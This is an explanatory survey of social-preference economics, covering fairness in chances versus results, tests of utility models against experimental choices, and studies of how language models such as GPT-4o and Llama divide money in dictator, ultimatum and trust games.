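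In *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026) summarise the menu by its most generous option instead. They want to explain why adding an option sometimes makes people more likely to choose an existing one, as happened for 42% of dictators in a 2025 experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu. In their model, this can happen only if the new option is more generous than all the existing ones, and only the less selfish options become more likely. For example, adding the chance to give away all $10 can make an even split more likely, but it can't make keeping everything more likely. The 42% figure does not show whether the increases met these conditions.

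List's experiment suggests that they may occur elsewhere. An option to take $1 does not change the most generous option on the menu, so under Hashidate and Yoshihara's model it should make giving exactly nothing less common. Under the model of Cox and colleagues, it reduces the recipient's minimum payoff from $5 to $4, which makes giving nothing look less selfish. The share of dictators giving exactly nothing rose from 29% to about 45%, which favours the model of Cox and colleagues, but List had too few dictators to settle the question. An experiment with about 140 dictators in each version would have a good chance of detecting a difference that large.

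## Can a system that maximises expected value care about fair chances?

The utility functions described so far assign numbers to results that are certain. When the result depends on chance, modellers usually multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add the products. The total is the expected utility of the gamble, and a system that maximises expected reward ranks gambles in the same way.

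Maximising expected value has trouble with an ordinary preference. A mother has one sweet and two children, and she doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either child. Machina (1989) discussed this case in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. It builds on an objection to expected utility in social choices that Diamond (1967) raised in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*.

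Most people seem to agree with the mother. In *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods* (Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, 2013), 56 people were asked to imagine themselves in her position, and about 95% chose the coin. Another 101 people read that the sweet was green and that only one of the children liked green sweets best, and 67% of them still chose the coin. The question was hypothetical, though, and being fair required no sacrifice from them.

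### Why the toss never wins

Let u(D) be the mother's utility if her daughter gets the sweet and u(S) her utility if her son does. If the daughter wins with probability p, the expected utility of the toss is

p · u(D) + (1 − p) · u(S)

The toss's expected value is an average of u(D) and u(S), so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. If they are equal, the toss is only as good as either gift. Building more fairness into u doesn't help, because the toss's value is still an average of whatever numbers the modeller chooses.

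The restriction comes from the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if P is at least as good as Q, then a gamble between P and any third option R must be at least as good as a gamble between Q and R at the same odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if someone ranks all gambles consistently, obeys this axiom and meets a technical continuity condition, they act as if maximising expected utility.

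For the mother, let P be "the daughter gets the sweet" and let Q and R both be "the son gets the sweet". The coin toss is an even gamble between P and R, and a gamble between Q and R always gives the sweet to the son. Since she is indifferent between P and Q, the axiom requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the sweet to her son.

The case for the axiom is that if the coin selects R, it makes no difference whether the other option was P or Q, so only the difference between P and Q should count. The mother disagrees. She thinks giving the sweet to her daughter on heads is fair because her son would have got it on tails.

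### Equal chances and equal results

Tossing a coin to decide which of two children gets a sweet gives them equal chances but unequal results. Economists call fairness in chances *ex ante* and fairness in results *ex post*. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) proved that each kind of fairness conflicts with a common assumption about gambles.

Their first result extends the mother's problem to people who have their own stake in the outcome. Suppose Anna slightly prefers a division that gives her £8 and Ben £5 to one that gives them £7 each. She then faces a coin toss in which heads gives her £1,000 and Ben nothing, and she must choose which of the two divisions tails will give. She may now prefer £7 each, because Ben already bears the risk of getting nothing. That choice violates independence. None of the payoff models described earlier can produce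 it if the modeller extends them to gambles by taking expected utility.

The modeller could instead put each person's expected payoff into the formula. A toss for £10 then counts as £5 each, so there is no inequality for the envy-and-guilt formula to penalise. But a toss that gives both people £10 or both nothing also counts as £5 each. The formula therefore implies that Anna is indifferent between the two tosses, although the first always leaves one of them with £10 and the other with nothing.

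Fudenberg and Levine's second result shows that, if the two sides of a coin are interchangeable, someone who cares about equal results can't judge her own gambles without considering other people's. Suppose Ben wins a prize on tails, and Anna would rather win on tails too, so that they win or lose together. If her preference didn't depend on which side Ben wins on, she would still prefer tails when Ben wins on heads. But then exactly one of them would win, which is what she wanted to avoid.

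Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, found a narrow way to reconcile equal chances with expected utility. In their example, Alice has two options worth 5 and 15 to her when nobody else is involved. With Bob present, each is worth 1 less because it leaves their expected payoffs unequal, and an even gamble between them removes the inequality. Expected utility requires that gamble to be worth 9, the average of 4 and 14. Because the gamble carries no social loss, it must also be worth 9 when Alice is alone, rather than 10, the average of 5 and 15. Her dislike of gambling when alone must therefore exactly match the value she places on the equality that gambling brings when Bob is present.

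### Weighing one against the other

In Saito's *Social Preferences under Risk* (2013), a man finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to tell his brother. If he keeps it secretly he will feel guilty, and if they toss a coin and he loses he will feel envy. Saito's utility for such a gamble is

V = δ · U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) · expected U(payoffs)

where U is the envy-and-guilt formula and delta (δ), between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. At δ = 0 this is ordinary expected utility, and at δ = 1 only expected payoffs count. The table applies the formula to a £10 prize with α = 1, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9.

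| Option | U of expected payoffs | Expected U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prize | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Toss for it | 5 | −3 | 4.2 |
| Toss in which both win £10 or neither does | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Tossing a coin for a single prize scores slightly higher than keeping it, which would be impossible under expected utility for someone who prefers winning to losing. Saito shows that, if envy is stronger than guilt, a person shares the chance evenly when δ is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β), which is 0.875 in the example. If β is below one half, this threshold is above 1 and no value of δ is high enough, so in this model only people with strong enough guilt to split money evenly would share chances.

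### What people choose

Sandroni and colleagues used real money to test the preference for tossing a coin, in Munich in 2008. One participant chose between €7.50 for herself and nothing for a partner, €5 each, and a coin toss to decide between those options. In a second version, the partner got 50 cents under the selfish option, and tossing cost both people 10 cents. Other participants chose between keeping €1 and giving it to the Red Cross, or between keeping €7.50 and paying €2.50 of it for a mug and some tea bags.

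| Choice | Kept the money | Tossed the coin | Gave or bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, free toss | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Partner, toss cost 10 cents each | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| Red Cross | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| Mug | 54% | 6% | 40% |

Someone who maximises expected utility might toss a coin between two equally good options if the toss were free, but she would not pay for it. The low figure for the mug also makes it unlikely that people tossed the coin out of carelessness. In a standard test with hypothetical gambles, 35% of those who faced the free toss violated expected utility, but only one of them also tossed the coin. The wish to toss therefore doesn't seem to come from a general difficulty with probabilities.

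However, the toss in this experiment did not equalise chances. It gave the chooser €6.25 on average and her partner €2.50, so some participants may simply have wanted a compromise between keeping the money and sharing it.

*Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2012) offered a cleaner test. At the University of Maryland, 76 dictators each divided 100 tokens in six tasks. In one task, each token was a 1% chance of winning a single $10 prize, and either the dictator or the recipient always won. A dictator who cared only about results and preferred winning to losing should have kept every token. But 43% gave some away and 16% gave exactly half. The average gift was 18 tokens, compared with 21 in an ordinary dictator game.

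The dictators cared about more than equal chances. In another task, they gave up guaranteed money to buy the recipient a chance of a prize. They gave less than in the ordinary game, even though the expected payoffs were the same. Brock and colleagues conclude that a combination of fairness in chances and fairness in outcomes probably describes behaviour best.

Saito's formula combines them, but it fits these results only loosely. It predicts that a dictator will either keep all the chances or share them equally, but about a quarter of the dictators did neither. The formula also doesn't easily account for how common sharing was. In the mixture of types that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, only 40% of people have a β above one half, and nearly all of that 40% would need a very high δ to produce as much sharing as Brock and colleagues observed.

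The formula did no better in the 2025 experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu, in which 104 dictators assigned probabilities to divisions of $10. Hashidate and Yoshihara report that it explained 27% of the dictators, while an older model by Epstein and Segal explained 41%. Both models allow mixing between at most two divisions, but many dictators spread their probabilities over more. Hashidate and Yoshihara suggest that some people randomise because committing to the selfish option is uncomfortable when a generous one is available. Such people would be using the coin more to avoid a firm decision than to give the recipient a fair chance.

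### Harsanyi's defence

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that social choices should satisfy the axioms of expected utility. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) restates and extends his theorem, which assumes that each person's preferences and society's preferences obey these axioms, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If a sweet is worth 1 to whichever of two children gets it, and both children count equally, the sum is 1 whether or not a coin toss decides who gets it.

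Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. If she might be either child, she has a 50% chance of getting the sweet whether the mother tosses a coin or gives the sweet to the daughter, so the toss makes no difference to her. The son can reply that the observer's chance is imaginary, and that he never had any chance if his mother gives the sweet to his sister. Diamond therefore objected to applying the independence axiom to social choices, where the way of choosing can matter as well as the result.

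A second defence is that a mother who violates independence can't keep to her plan. Suppose the daughter wins the toss. The son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the sweet to his sister, so she should toss again. By the same reasoning she would have to keep tossing until he won, and then his sister could make the same complaint. Machina replies that the argument assumes that only what can still happen matters. The mother doesn't accept this, because her son has already had his chance.

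Harsanyi's approach has an advantage over a concern for equal results. Suppose two people who care only about their own money can either toss a coin for a single prize of £11 or take part in a toss that gives them both £10 or both nothing. Each prefers the first, but a planner who wants equal results may impose the second. A planner who maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights, never overrules a preference that everyone shares.

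Grant and colleagues (2010) kept this advantage while allowing for a concern about equal chances. They calculate each person's expected utility first, then apply a curve to each result before adding them. If the curve is a square root, giving the sweet to the daughter scores √1 + √0 = 1, while a toss scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. Society's preferences then violate independence, although each individual's still satisfy it. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the method can't represent a concern about equal results.

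Defenders of expected utility can also describe the outcomes in more detail, so that winning the sweet after a toss differs from receiving it without one, but this reduces the theory's predictive power, as discussed earlier. Hosoya raises a different doubt about Harsanyi's axioms. Combined with a similar theorem about how strongly people want improvements, they imply that strength of desire and attitude to risk share a single scale, although the two seem to be separate things. Hosoya concludes that one of the axioms is much stronger than it looks.

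### Assistants that allocate scarce places

Suppose an assistant fills cancelled appointments at a clinic by scoring the patients on the waiting list and choosing the one with the highest score. If two patients score 0.71 and 0.70 every week, the first gets every appointment. Letting the assistant toss a coin between them changes nothing, because the toss has an expected score of 0.705, which is still below 0.71. If the scores are tied and the software takes whoever comes first on the list, the second patient still never gets an appointment.

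The clinic could require the assistant to draw lots whenever scores are nearly equal, or to set each patient's chance using the square-root method. If the two patients' expected benefits are a and b, this method gives the first patient a chance of a/(a + b). Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 give almost even chances, and a patient who would benefit twice as much as the other gets a two-thirds chance. However, a patient who would benefit ten times as much still misses out on the appointment about 9% of the time, which would be hard to defend if it were urgent.

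When the same patients compete every week, taking turns is better than tossing a coin, because it equalises results over time as well as chances. Taking turns is impossible with a single school place. An assistant that allocates the place by lot has to record that it has drawn, or it may face the son's argument and draw again.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) describes a learning system that directly sets the probability of choosing each option. The system repeatedly picks one option for a whole group and learns what each person gains from it. Each person has an equal share of the probability, which goes to their favourite option. If two flatmates prefer one film and a third prefers another, the system chooses the first film two thirds of the time. A system that maximised the total gain might choose it every time.

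Giving people an equal say can leave everyone worse off on average when a good compromise exists. Suppose three friends each value their own favourite restaurant at 1, their friends' favourites at 0 and a fourth restaurant at 0.9. The equal-say rule never picks the fourth, so each friend gets an average of 0.33 instead of 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they regard having one's preferences represented as valuable in itself.

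## How are models of social preference tested against behaviour?

When Fehr and Schmidt proposed the envy-and-guilt formula in 1999, they chose its weights by hand. A modeller who can adjust weights freely can fit many results after the fact, so researchers have looked for stricter tests. In the weakest, they check only whether a person's choices could come from some utility function. In harder tests, they estimate the weights from a person's choices and then check whether those weights predict choices not used in the estimate.

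### Consistency across budgets

Suppose Anna has 60 tokens to divide with Ben. In one task, each token is worth 2 points to her if she keeps it or 1 point to Ben if she passes it on. She keeps 10, so she gets 20 points and he gets 50. In another task, each token is worth 1 point to her or 2 to Ben. She keeps 50, so she gets 50 points and he gets 20.

No utility function that rises with both Anna's and Ben's payoffs can produce both of these choices. In the first task, Anna chose 20 points for herself and 50 for Ben when she could have kept 25 tokens, which would have given her 50 and Ben 35. Such a function ranks 50 and 35 above 50 and 20, so her choice implies that she prefers 20 and 50 to 50 and 20. In the second task, she chose 50 for herself and 20 for Ben when she could have had 20 and given Ben 80. The function ranks 20 and 80 above 20 and 50, so this choice implies the opposite preference.

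Economists call the general condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If Anna chooses A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, her choices reveal a preference for A over C. She violates GARP if she then chooses C when she could have had A with tokens to spare. For budgets like these, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

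Andreoni and Miller applied this test to the 176 economics students in their experiment with varying prices of giving. Each student faced eight or eleven budgets. Eighteen students violated the axiom, but 14 of them would have passed with a tiny change in their choices. Economists measure how serious a violation is by shrinking the budgets until it disappears, and the score is the percentage of the budget that remains. Anna's score is 75%, because she could have bought the division she rejected with 45 of her 60 tokens. Only three students scored below 95%, so the other 98% were consistent or very nearly so.

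This result would mean little if the test were easy to pass, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78% violated the axiom on the eight budgets and 95% on the eleven. When they built artificial people by mixing the students' choices, 76% and 86% violated it. The students' consistency therefore came from how each student's choices fitted together.

People with different utility functions can pass the test. Somebody who would pay to make Ben poorer passes, for example, because she keeps every token, as a selfish person would. To detect such people, Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of the students a fixed division of tokens and let them choose what each token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. If the student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, choosing the full value gave the student $1 and the other person $13. Eight students lowered the value at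 least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person, although this also cost them money. The constant-elasticity function that fitted the other tasks cannot explain those choices.

### Estimating the weights

Structural estimation goes further by fitting the parameters of a stated utility function. Since people do not always choose the same way twice, the modeller also needs a rule for errors. The usual one is the exponential rule that many AI systems also use to learn from human choices, which economists call the logit rule. For a choice between A and B, it gives the probability of A as

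P(A) = exp(U_A / λ) / [exp(U_A / λ) + exp(U_B / λ)]

where U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options and lambda (λ) is the amount of noise. Suppose a dictator with a guilt weight β of 0.4 can take £8 and leave £2, or split the money evenly. Her utilities are 5.6 and 5. With λ = 0.1 she almost always takes the £8, with λ = 0.5 she takes it 77% of the time, and with λ = 2 only 57% of the time.

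The modeller multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices and searches for the parameters that maximise the product. Varying the payoffs helps to narrow the range of possible parameter values. If a dictator makes no errors and prefers £5 each to £8 for herself and £2 for the other player, her β must be above 0.5. If she also prefers £8 for herself and £4 for the other player to £5 each, her β must be below 0.75. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of utility to noise, so doubling every weight and λ leaves them unchanged. The modeller therefore has to fix the scale, for example by giving the chooser's own money a weight of 1.

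*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and computer scientists arrived at this rule separately. Computer scientists want a reward function to train a machine, while economists want to predict what people would do under new conditions. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data alone can't show what a much lower tax would do. Researchers estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and then calculated how they would respond to a lower tax.

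*Estimating social preferences and Kantian morality in strategic interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) uses the logit rule to estimate social preferences from an experiment at Tilburg University. Each of the 136 participants played 18 games: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Participants decided what they would do in both roles and estimated what others would do. The experimenters paid them for their choices in one randomly selected game and for the accuracy of their estimates in another.

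The utility function combined envy and guilt with the Kantian idea of acting as one would want everyone to act:

U = (1 − k) · own payoff − α · amount behind − β · amount ahead + k · own payoff if both players used her strategy

Each term is an average over the outcomes the participant thought possible. The table shows the estimates for 112 participants, first with one set of weights for everyone and then with a separate set for each of two types. Van Leeuwen and Alger left out the other 24 because at least one of their individual weights had an absolute value of 2 or more, which suggests that the function did not describe them well.

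| Group | Share | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody together | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| First of two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Second of two types | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The estimated envy is much weaker than Fehr and Schmidt assumed, as their weights average 0.85 for envy and 0.32 for guilt. Part of the difference comes from the 10% of people to whom they assigned an extreme envy weight (α) of 4. The Tilburg participants were also unusually willing to accept bad offers. When the proposer kept 85 of 100 points, 81% of responders accepted the remaining 15, even though refusing would have given both players 10.

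The average guilt weight of 0.24 fits neither type. People in the second type planned to defect in every position in 84% of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 40% for the first type. A model that used the average weights for everyone would predict too much cooperation from the second type and too little from the first.

Neither type was purely selfish. But when van Leeuwen and Alger fitted a separate function to each person and penalised extra parameters, self-interest best described 21 of the 112 people. Some of those 21 may have had weak social preferences that 18 games per person were too few to detect. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) have since tested the language model GPT-4o on the same three kinds of game.

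### Different motives, same choices

These estimates could not have come from the dictator game, because altruists and Kantians behave identically in it, as van Leeuwen and Alger showed in a 2021 draft. Suppose the experimenter triples every pound given, and Anna decides how much to give Ben before she learns which of them will be the dictator. If she is an altruist with weight w on Ben's payoff, each pound she gives changes her utility by 3w − 1, so she gives everything if w is above one third.

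If she is a Kantian, she puts weight 1 − k on her actual payoff, which falls by £1 for each pound given. She puts weight k on what she would get if everyone gave as she does. This payoff rises by £2, because she would lose £1 as the dictator and gain £3 as the recipient. The weighted change per pound given is 2k − (1 − k), or 3k − 1, so she gives everything if k is above one third. Changing the multiplier changes both thresholds by the same amount.

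A trust game can separate the two motives. In one Tilburg version, both players got 30 points if the trustor did not invest. If she invested and the trustee kept the proceeds, she got 10 and he got 90. If he shared, both got 50, 60 or 70 points, depending on the game. Suppose Anna, the trustor, is sure that the trustee will keep the proceeds. A larger shared reward can still lead her to invest if she is a Kantian who would share as the trustee, but not if she cares only about the payoffs she expects.

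That reasoning works only if the modeller knows what Anna expects. As the shared reward rose from 50 to 70 points, the proportion of participants who invested rose from 18% to 46%, and participants' average estimate of how many trustees would share rose from 19% to 31%. Someone who saw only the choices could mistake this growing confidence for a moral concern. Van Leeuwen and Alger also repeated their estimates using what people did instead of what participants said they expected. The estimates for the type with no guilt then implied spite, with a negative β, and the model fitted less well.

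Attitudes to risk matter even more, because a proposer's fear of refusal can be mistaken for guilt. The estimates in the table assume that people judge risky earnings only by their average. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed instead that each extra point matters less to people the more they have, the average guilt weight fell from 0.24 to −0.01 and the Kantian weight doubled to 0.20. This version fitted the choices better, so the experiment leaves it unclear whether the average participant minded being ahead at all.

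Researchers can reduce such problems by removing strategy from the task and varying the payoffs widely. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 73 students take turns choosing between two divisions of points and predicting what others would choose. All four payoffs varied at random between 1 and 5, which allows 625 combinations, so no utility function could fit the data best just because it suited a few selected games. Predictions were private, so participants had no reason to use them to impress or influence the other player. The predictions measured participants' beliefs about other people's motives separately from their own preferences.

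Stanley and colleagues compared 476 utility functions, with a penalty for complexity. The winner had seven parameters and took the general form

U = a·x^r + b·y^r − α · max(y − x, 0)^r − β · max(x − y, 0)^r

where x and y are the chooser's and the other person's payoffs, a and b are the weights on them, and r allows large amounts to count more or less than proportionally. On average, the weight on a person's own payoff was about three times the weight on the other's. About 27% of participants had a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

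The function is meant to separate altruism from envy and guilt, but it can do so only if r differs from 1. With r = 1, somebody with a = 1, b = 0, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 (no altruism but some guilt) gets a utility of 6.5 when she has £8 and the other person has £2, and −1 when the amounts are reversed. Somebody with a = 0.75, b = 0.25, α = 0.75 and β = 0 (altruism but no guilt) gets the same utility from these and all other divisions, so no experiment could tell the two apart. Stanley and colleagues estimated r to be above 1, but their separation of the motives depends heavily on that curvature.

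The method was also tested on 945 simulated pairs with known preferences, using a simpler function without envy or guilt. Estimated altruism correlated with the true value at 0.755, so it captured about 57% of the variation even though the model was correct. Real participants were probably harder to measure, because they had eight seconds for each decision and earned course credit rather than money. For 16% of them, the estimated weight on their own payoff was negative, which is easier to explain by haste or indifference than by a wish to have less.

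### Choices held back from the model

A model can fit well because it rules out very little. The logit rule implies that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, but Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu found that it did for many of the dictators they studied. Hashidate and Yoshihara report that a looser model, which lets the cost of randomising change freely with the menu, accounted for 79% of the dictators. But that model doesn't restrict which new options can make an existing one more likely, so it is little help in predicting choices from a new menu.

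One way to test a model is to fit it to some of a person's choices and predict the rest. Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted each participant's weights to 17 of 18 games and predicted the participant's complete plan for the other game, leaving out each game in turn. A random guess would be right 20.8% of the time on average, because the trust and ultimatum games allow four plans and the prisoner's dilemmas allow eight.

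| Utility function | Plans predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | 48.8% |
| Envy and guilt | 55.2% |
| Envy, guilt and Kantian concern | 55.5% |
| Envy, guilt and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

Self-interest accounted for most of the improvement over guessing. Envy and guilt added about six percentage points, and reciprocity added another four. The Kantian weight clearly improved the fit to choices used to estimate the model, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, but it barely improved predictions of new choices. It helped more when van Leeuwen and Alger allowed for risk aversion and assumed only one or two types of participant.

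The extra reciprocity parameters helped predict behaviour, but that does not settle what motivated people. For one of the two types, the reciprocity weights had the opposite sign from what the theory implies. These participants seemed to mind being behind less after the other player had treated them unkindly. The parameters may therefore have captured some other regularity in these games.

In the same test, models predicted better when they allowed for differences between people. Models that gave everybody the same weights predicted between 44.0% and 48.8% of plans correctly, no better than a self-interest model with a separate noise level for each person. With two types of people, each with its own weights, the models that went beyond self-interest predicted 53.2% to 54.4%, and with three types 54.2% to 55.8%. A few types worked nearly as well as separate weights for each person, which are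 hard to estimate from 17 games.

A harder test is to predict people's choices in different games or at a later date. In *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) estimated three types from people's choices, none of them purely selfish, and found that the types were stable over time. In a 2016 version of the study, Bruhin and colleagues reported that knowing a person's type substantially improved predictions of their choices in additional games, and that estimating separate weights for each person added little or nothing. This is good evidence that the types capture lasting differences between people, though only within experiments. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found almost no link between behaviour in such games and helping outside the laboratory.

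Researchers can also use preferences estimated in one experiment to predict how other people behave in another. Andreoni and Miller did this for cooperation in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment of their own. They predicted that between 6% and 22% of choices would be cooperative, depending on what indifferent people chose, and the actual figure was 20%. In public goods games, their predictions roughly matched contributions in the first round but were too high for the last. Their utility function depended only on payoffs and could not represent what players learned about each other as they played.

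### Comparison with machine learning

An accuracy of 59% is hard to judge without knowing how predictable people are. The remaining errors might be random, or they might follow a pattern that the theory omits. Researchers can investigate this by training a flexible machine-learning system on the same choices, since it can use any regularity it finds without needing a theory of motives. If it predicts much better than the theory, the theory is missing a pattern in the choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger compared their models only with each other and with chance, so their results can't show how much predictable behaviour their models miss.

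Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, made such a comparison, but for a new kind of model. A type vector is a short list of traits with levels from 1 to 5, such as "altruism 2, risk aversion 4". Jackson and colleagues gave these lists to the language model GPT-4.1, described a game and asked it to choose. They looked for the traits and levels that best reproduced human choices. Their data came from 78,657 people in more than 35 countries, who had played up to ten roles in eight games, including the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games.

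For people who had played at least five roles, Jackson and colleagues set one game aside and found the type vector that best matched each person's other choices. They then asked GPT-4.1 to play the omitted game with that vector. As a benchmark, they trained a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. The trees learned from other people's choices in the omitted game, but the researchers used no data from that game to choose the type vectors.

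| Method of prediction | Average error, with decision trees = 1 |
|---|---|
| Best type vectors | 1.11 |
| Another person's choice, picked at random | 1.43 |
| Random guess | 1.73 |

Type vectors thus closed about three quarters of the gap between copying a random person and using the trained system. This figure is somewhat high because Jackson and colleagues used whichever number of traits worked best for each game. GPT-4.1's training data may also have included descriptions of these well-known games. The benchmark is also imperfect. In two games the trees had slightly higher errors than the type vectors, and in one of these the trees were trained on only 31 people. A trained system's accuracy is a lower bound on how predictable behaviour is, and a better system or more data might predict more of it.

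The method also described some people much better than others. When Jackson and colleagues matched all of a person's choices at once, no type vector came within 10% of the available range on average for 448 of 1,734 people. Many of the games took place in classrooms without payment, so some of these people may have played carelessly.

The traits that best fit behaviour are poor evidence of motives. Across all ten roles, the best-fitting combination of three traits was risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. It left out altruism and fairness, although the dictator game was included, which involves no risk, strategy or trust. For the dictator game alone, the best-fitting single trait was fairness.

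## What do language models do in the same experiments?

Researchers test a language model in these games by describing the rules in a prompt and asking for a choice. The model gets no money, so the payoffs are only numbers in the text. Its answers vary between runs, so researchers repeat each question dozens or hundreds of times, usually in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, all of which now have successors.

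### Dividing money

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) ran the ultimatum game with six models, varying the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. The table shows averages across all these versions. The last column is the smallest share each model said it would accept or advise a person to accept.

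| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish three patterns. GPT-5 mini was close to selfish, offering very little and accepting almost anything. Other answers resembled people's, with offers near half. In the third pattern, which is rare among people, models gave away much more than half.

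The same model could switch between patterns. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% resembles human offers, but it combines very different ones. By Araujo and Uhlig's estimates, the model offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advised a person against the same opponent. Four of the six models offered more to human responders than to AIs, while Gemma offered people about 24 percentage points less.

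The models also had to explain their offers. The explanations for selfish offers followed the textbook argument that a rational responder accepts any positive amount. Many of the explanations for generous offers described refusal as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that the AI would be sure to accept. In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the over-generous offers reflect the risk of refusal.

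If so, the models judged the risk badly. Offering $9 and keeping $1 makes sense only if an even split, which leaves $5, is less than a fifth as likely to be accepted. Llama 3.3 70B offered other AIs nearly everything, although it would have accepted a small share. A model's stated reason may also have little to do with how it chose the offer, as Araujo and Uhlig acknowledge.

Selfish offers could be just as costly. An assistant can reason correctly about a selfish opponent and still give terrible advice about bargaining with a person. If people refuse anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, someone who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when bargaining with another person would earn about 92% less than with the best offer.

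A model that is generous only to avoid having its offer refused should give less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten models in the two games. The instructions came from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in north-east India, where stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and asked each model 150 times in every condition.

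| More in the ultimatum game | More in the dictator game |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake) | GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A model that gave half in both games might be generous, but neither generosity nor self-interest explains well why the five models on the right gave less to a player who could punish them for it. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish a game where the other player could retaliate from one where they couldn't. Newer models did better within the GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini lines, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.1.

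Four of the ten models consistently offered more than the Indian participants in the ultimatum game, two consistently offered less, and for the other four it depended on the stake. People in the original experiment offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, but among the models only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily. Nine models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, although for some the effect was very small. Prior wealth made no significant difference to the human proposers' offers.

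DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the prompt can matter. With the Indian instructions, it gave dictator-game recipients nothing almost every time. When Li and Shirado (2025) described the game in their own words in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, the same model gave away 28% on average. Andersen and colleagues had worded the Indian instructions to encourage low offers so that they could see how responders would react. That wording probably explains part of the difference, although the two studies also used different sums of money.

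More recent results look closer to human behaviour. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment in June 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Each model's average offer was between 30% and 47%, and the extreme patterns disappeared. All five offered more to human responders, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and demanded 11 to 26 points more when they acted for a person. They still gave up between 25% and 63% of the payoff a proposer could have earned.

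Gu suggests that repeated rounds of training on human feedback have moved models towards human norms, and even that models now behave as if they were human. Comparing Gu's results with Araujo and Uhlig's can't establish either claim, because most of Araujo and Uhlig's models were small enough to run on a laptop, whereas Gu tested large commercial products. Size, the companies' hidden instructions and training could each explain the difference in results.

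### How much guilt and envy?

Lu and colleagues gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o the 18 games from the Tilburg University experiment, from which van Leeuwen and Alger estimated people's envy, guilt and Kantian concern. They presented each game 50 times and again asked for expectations as well as choices.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's estimate for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first in the dilemma | 30% | 97% | 53% |
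| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 67% |
| Cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 33% |
| Invest as trustor | 44% | 97% | 59% |
| Share as trustee | 33% | 95% | 64% |
| Propose an equal split | 51% | 96% | 61% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 63% |

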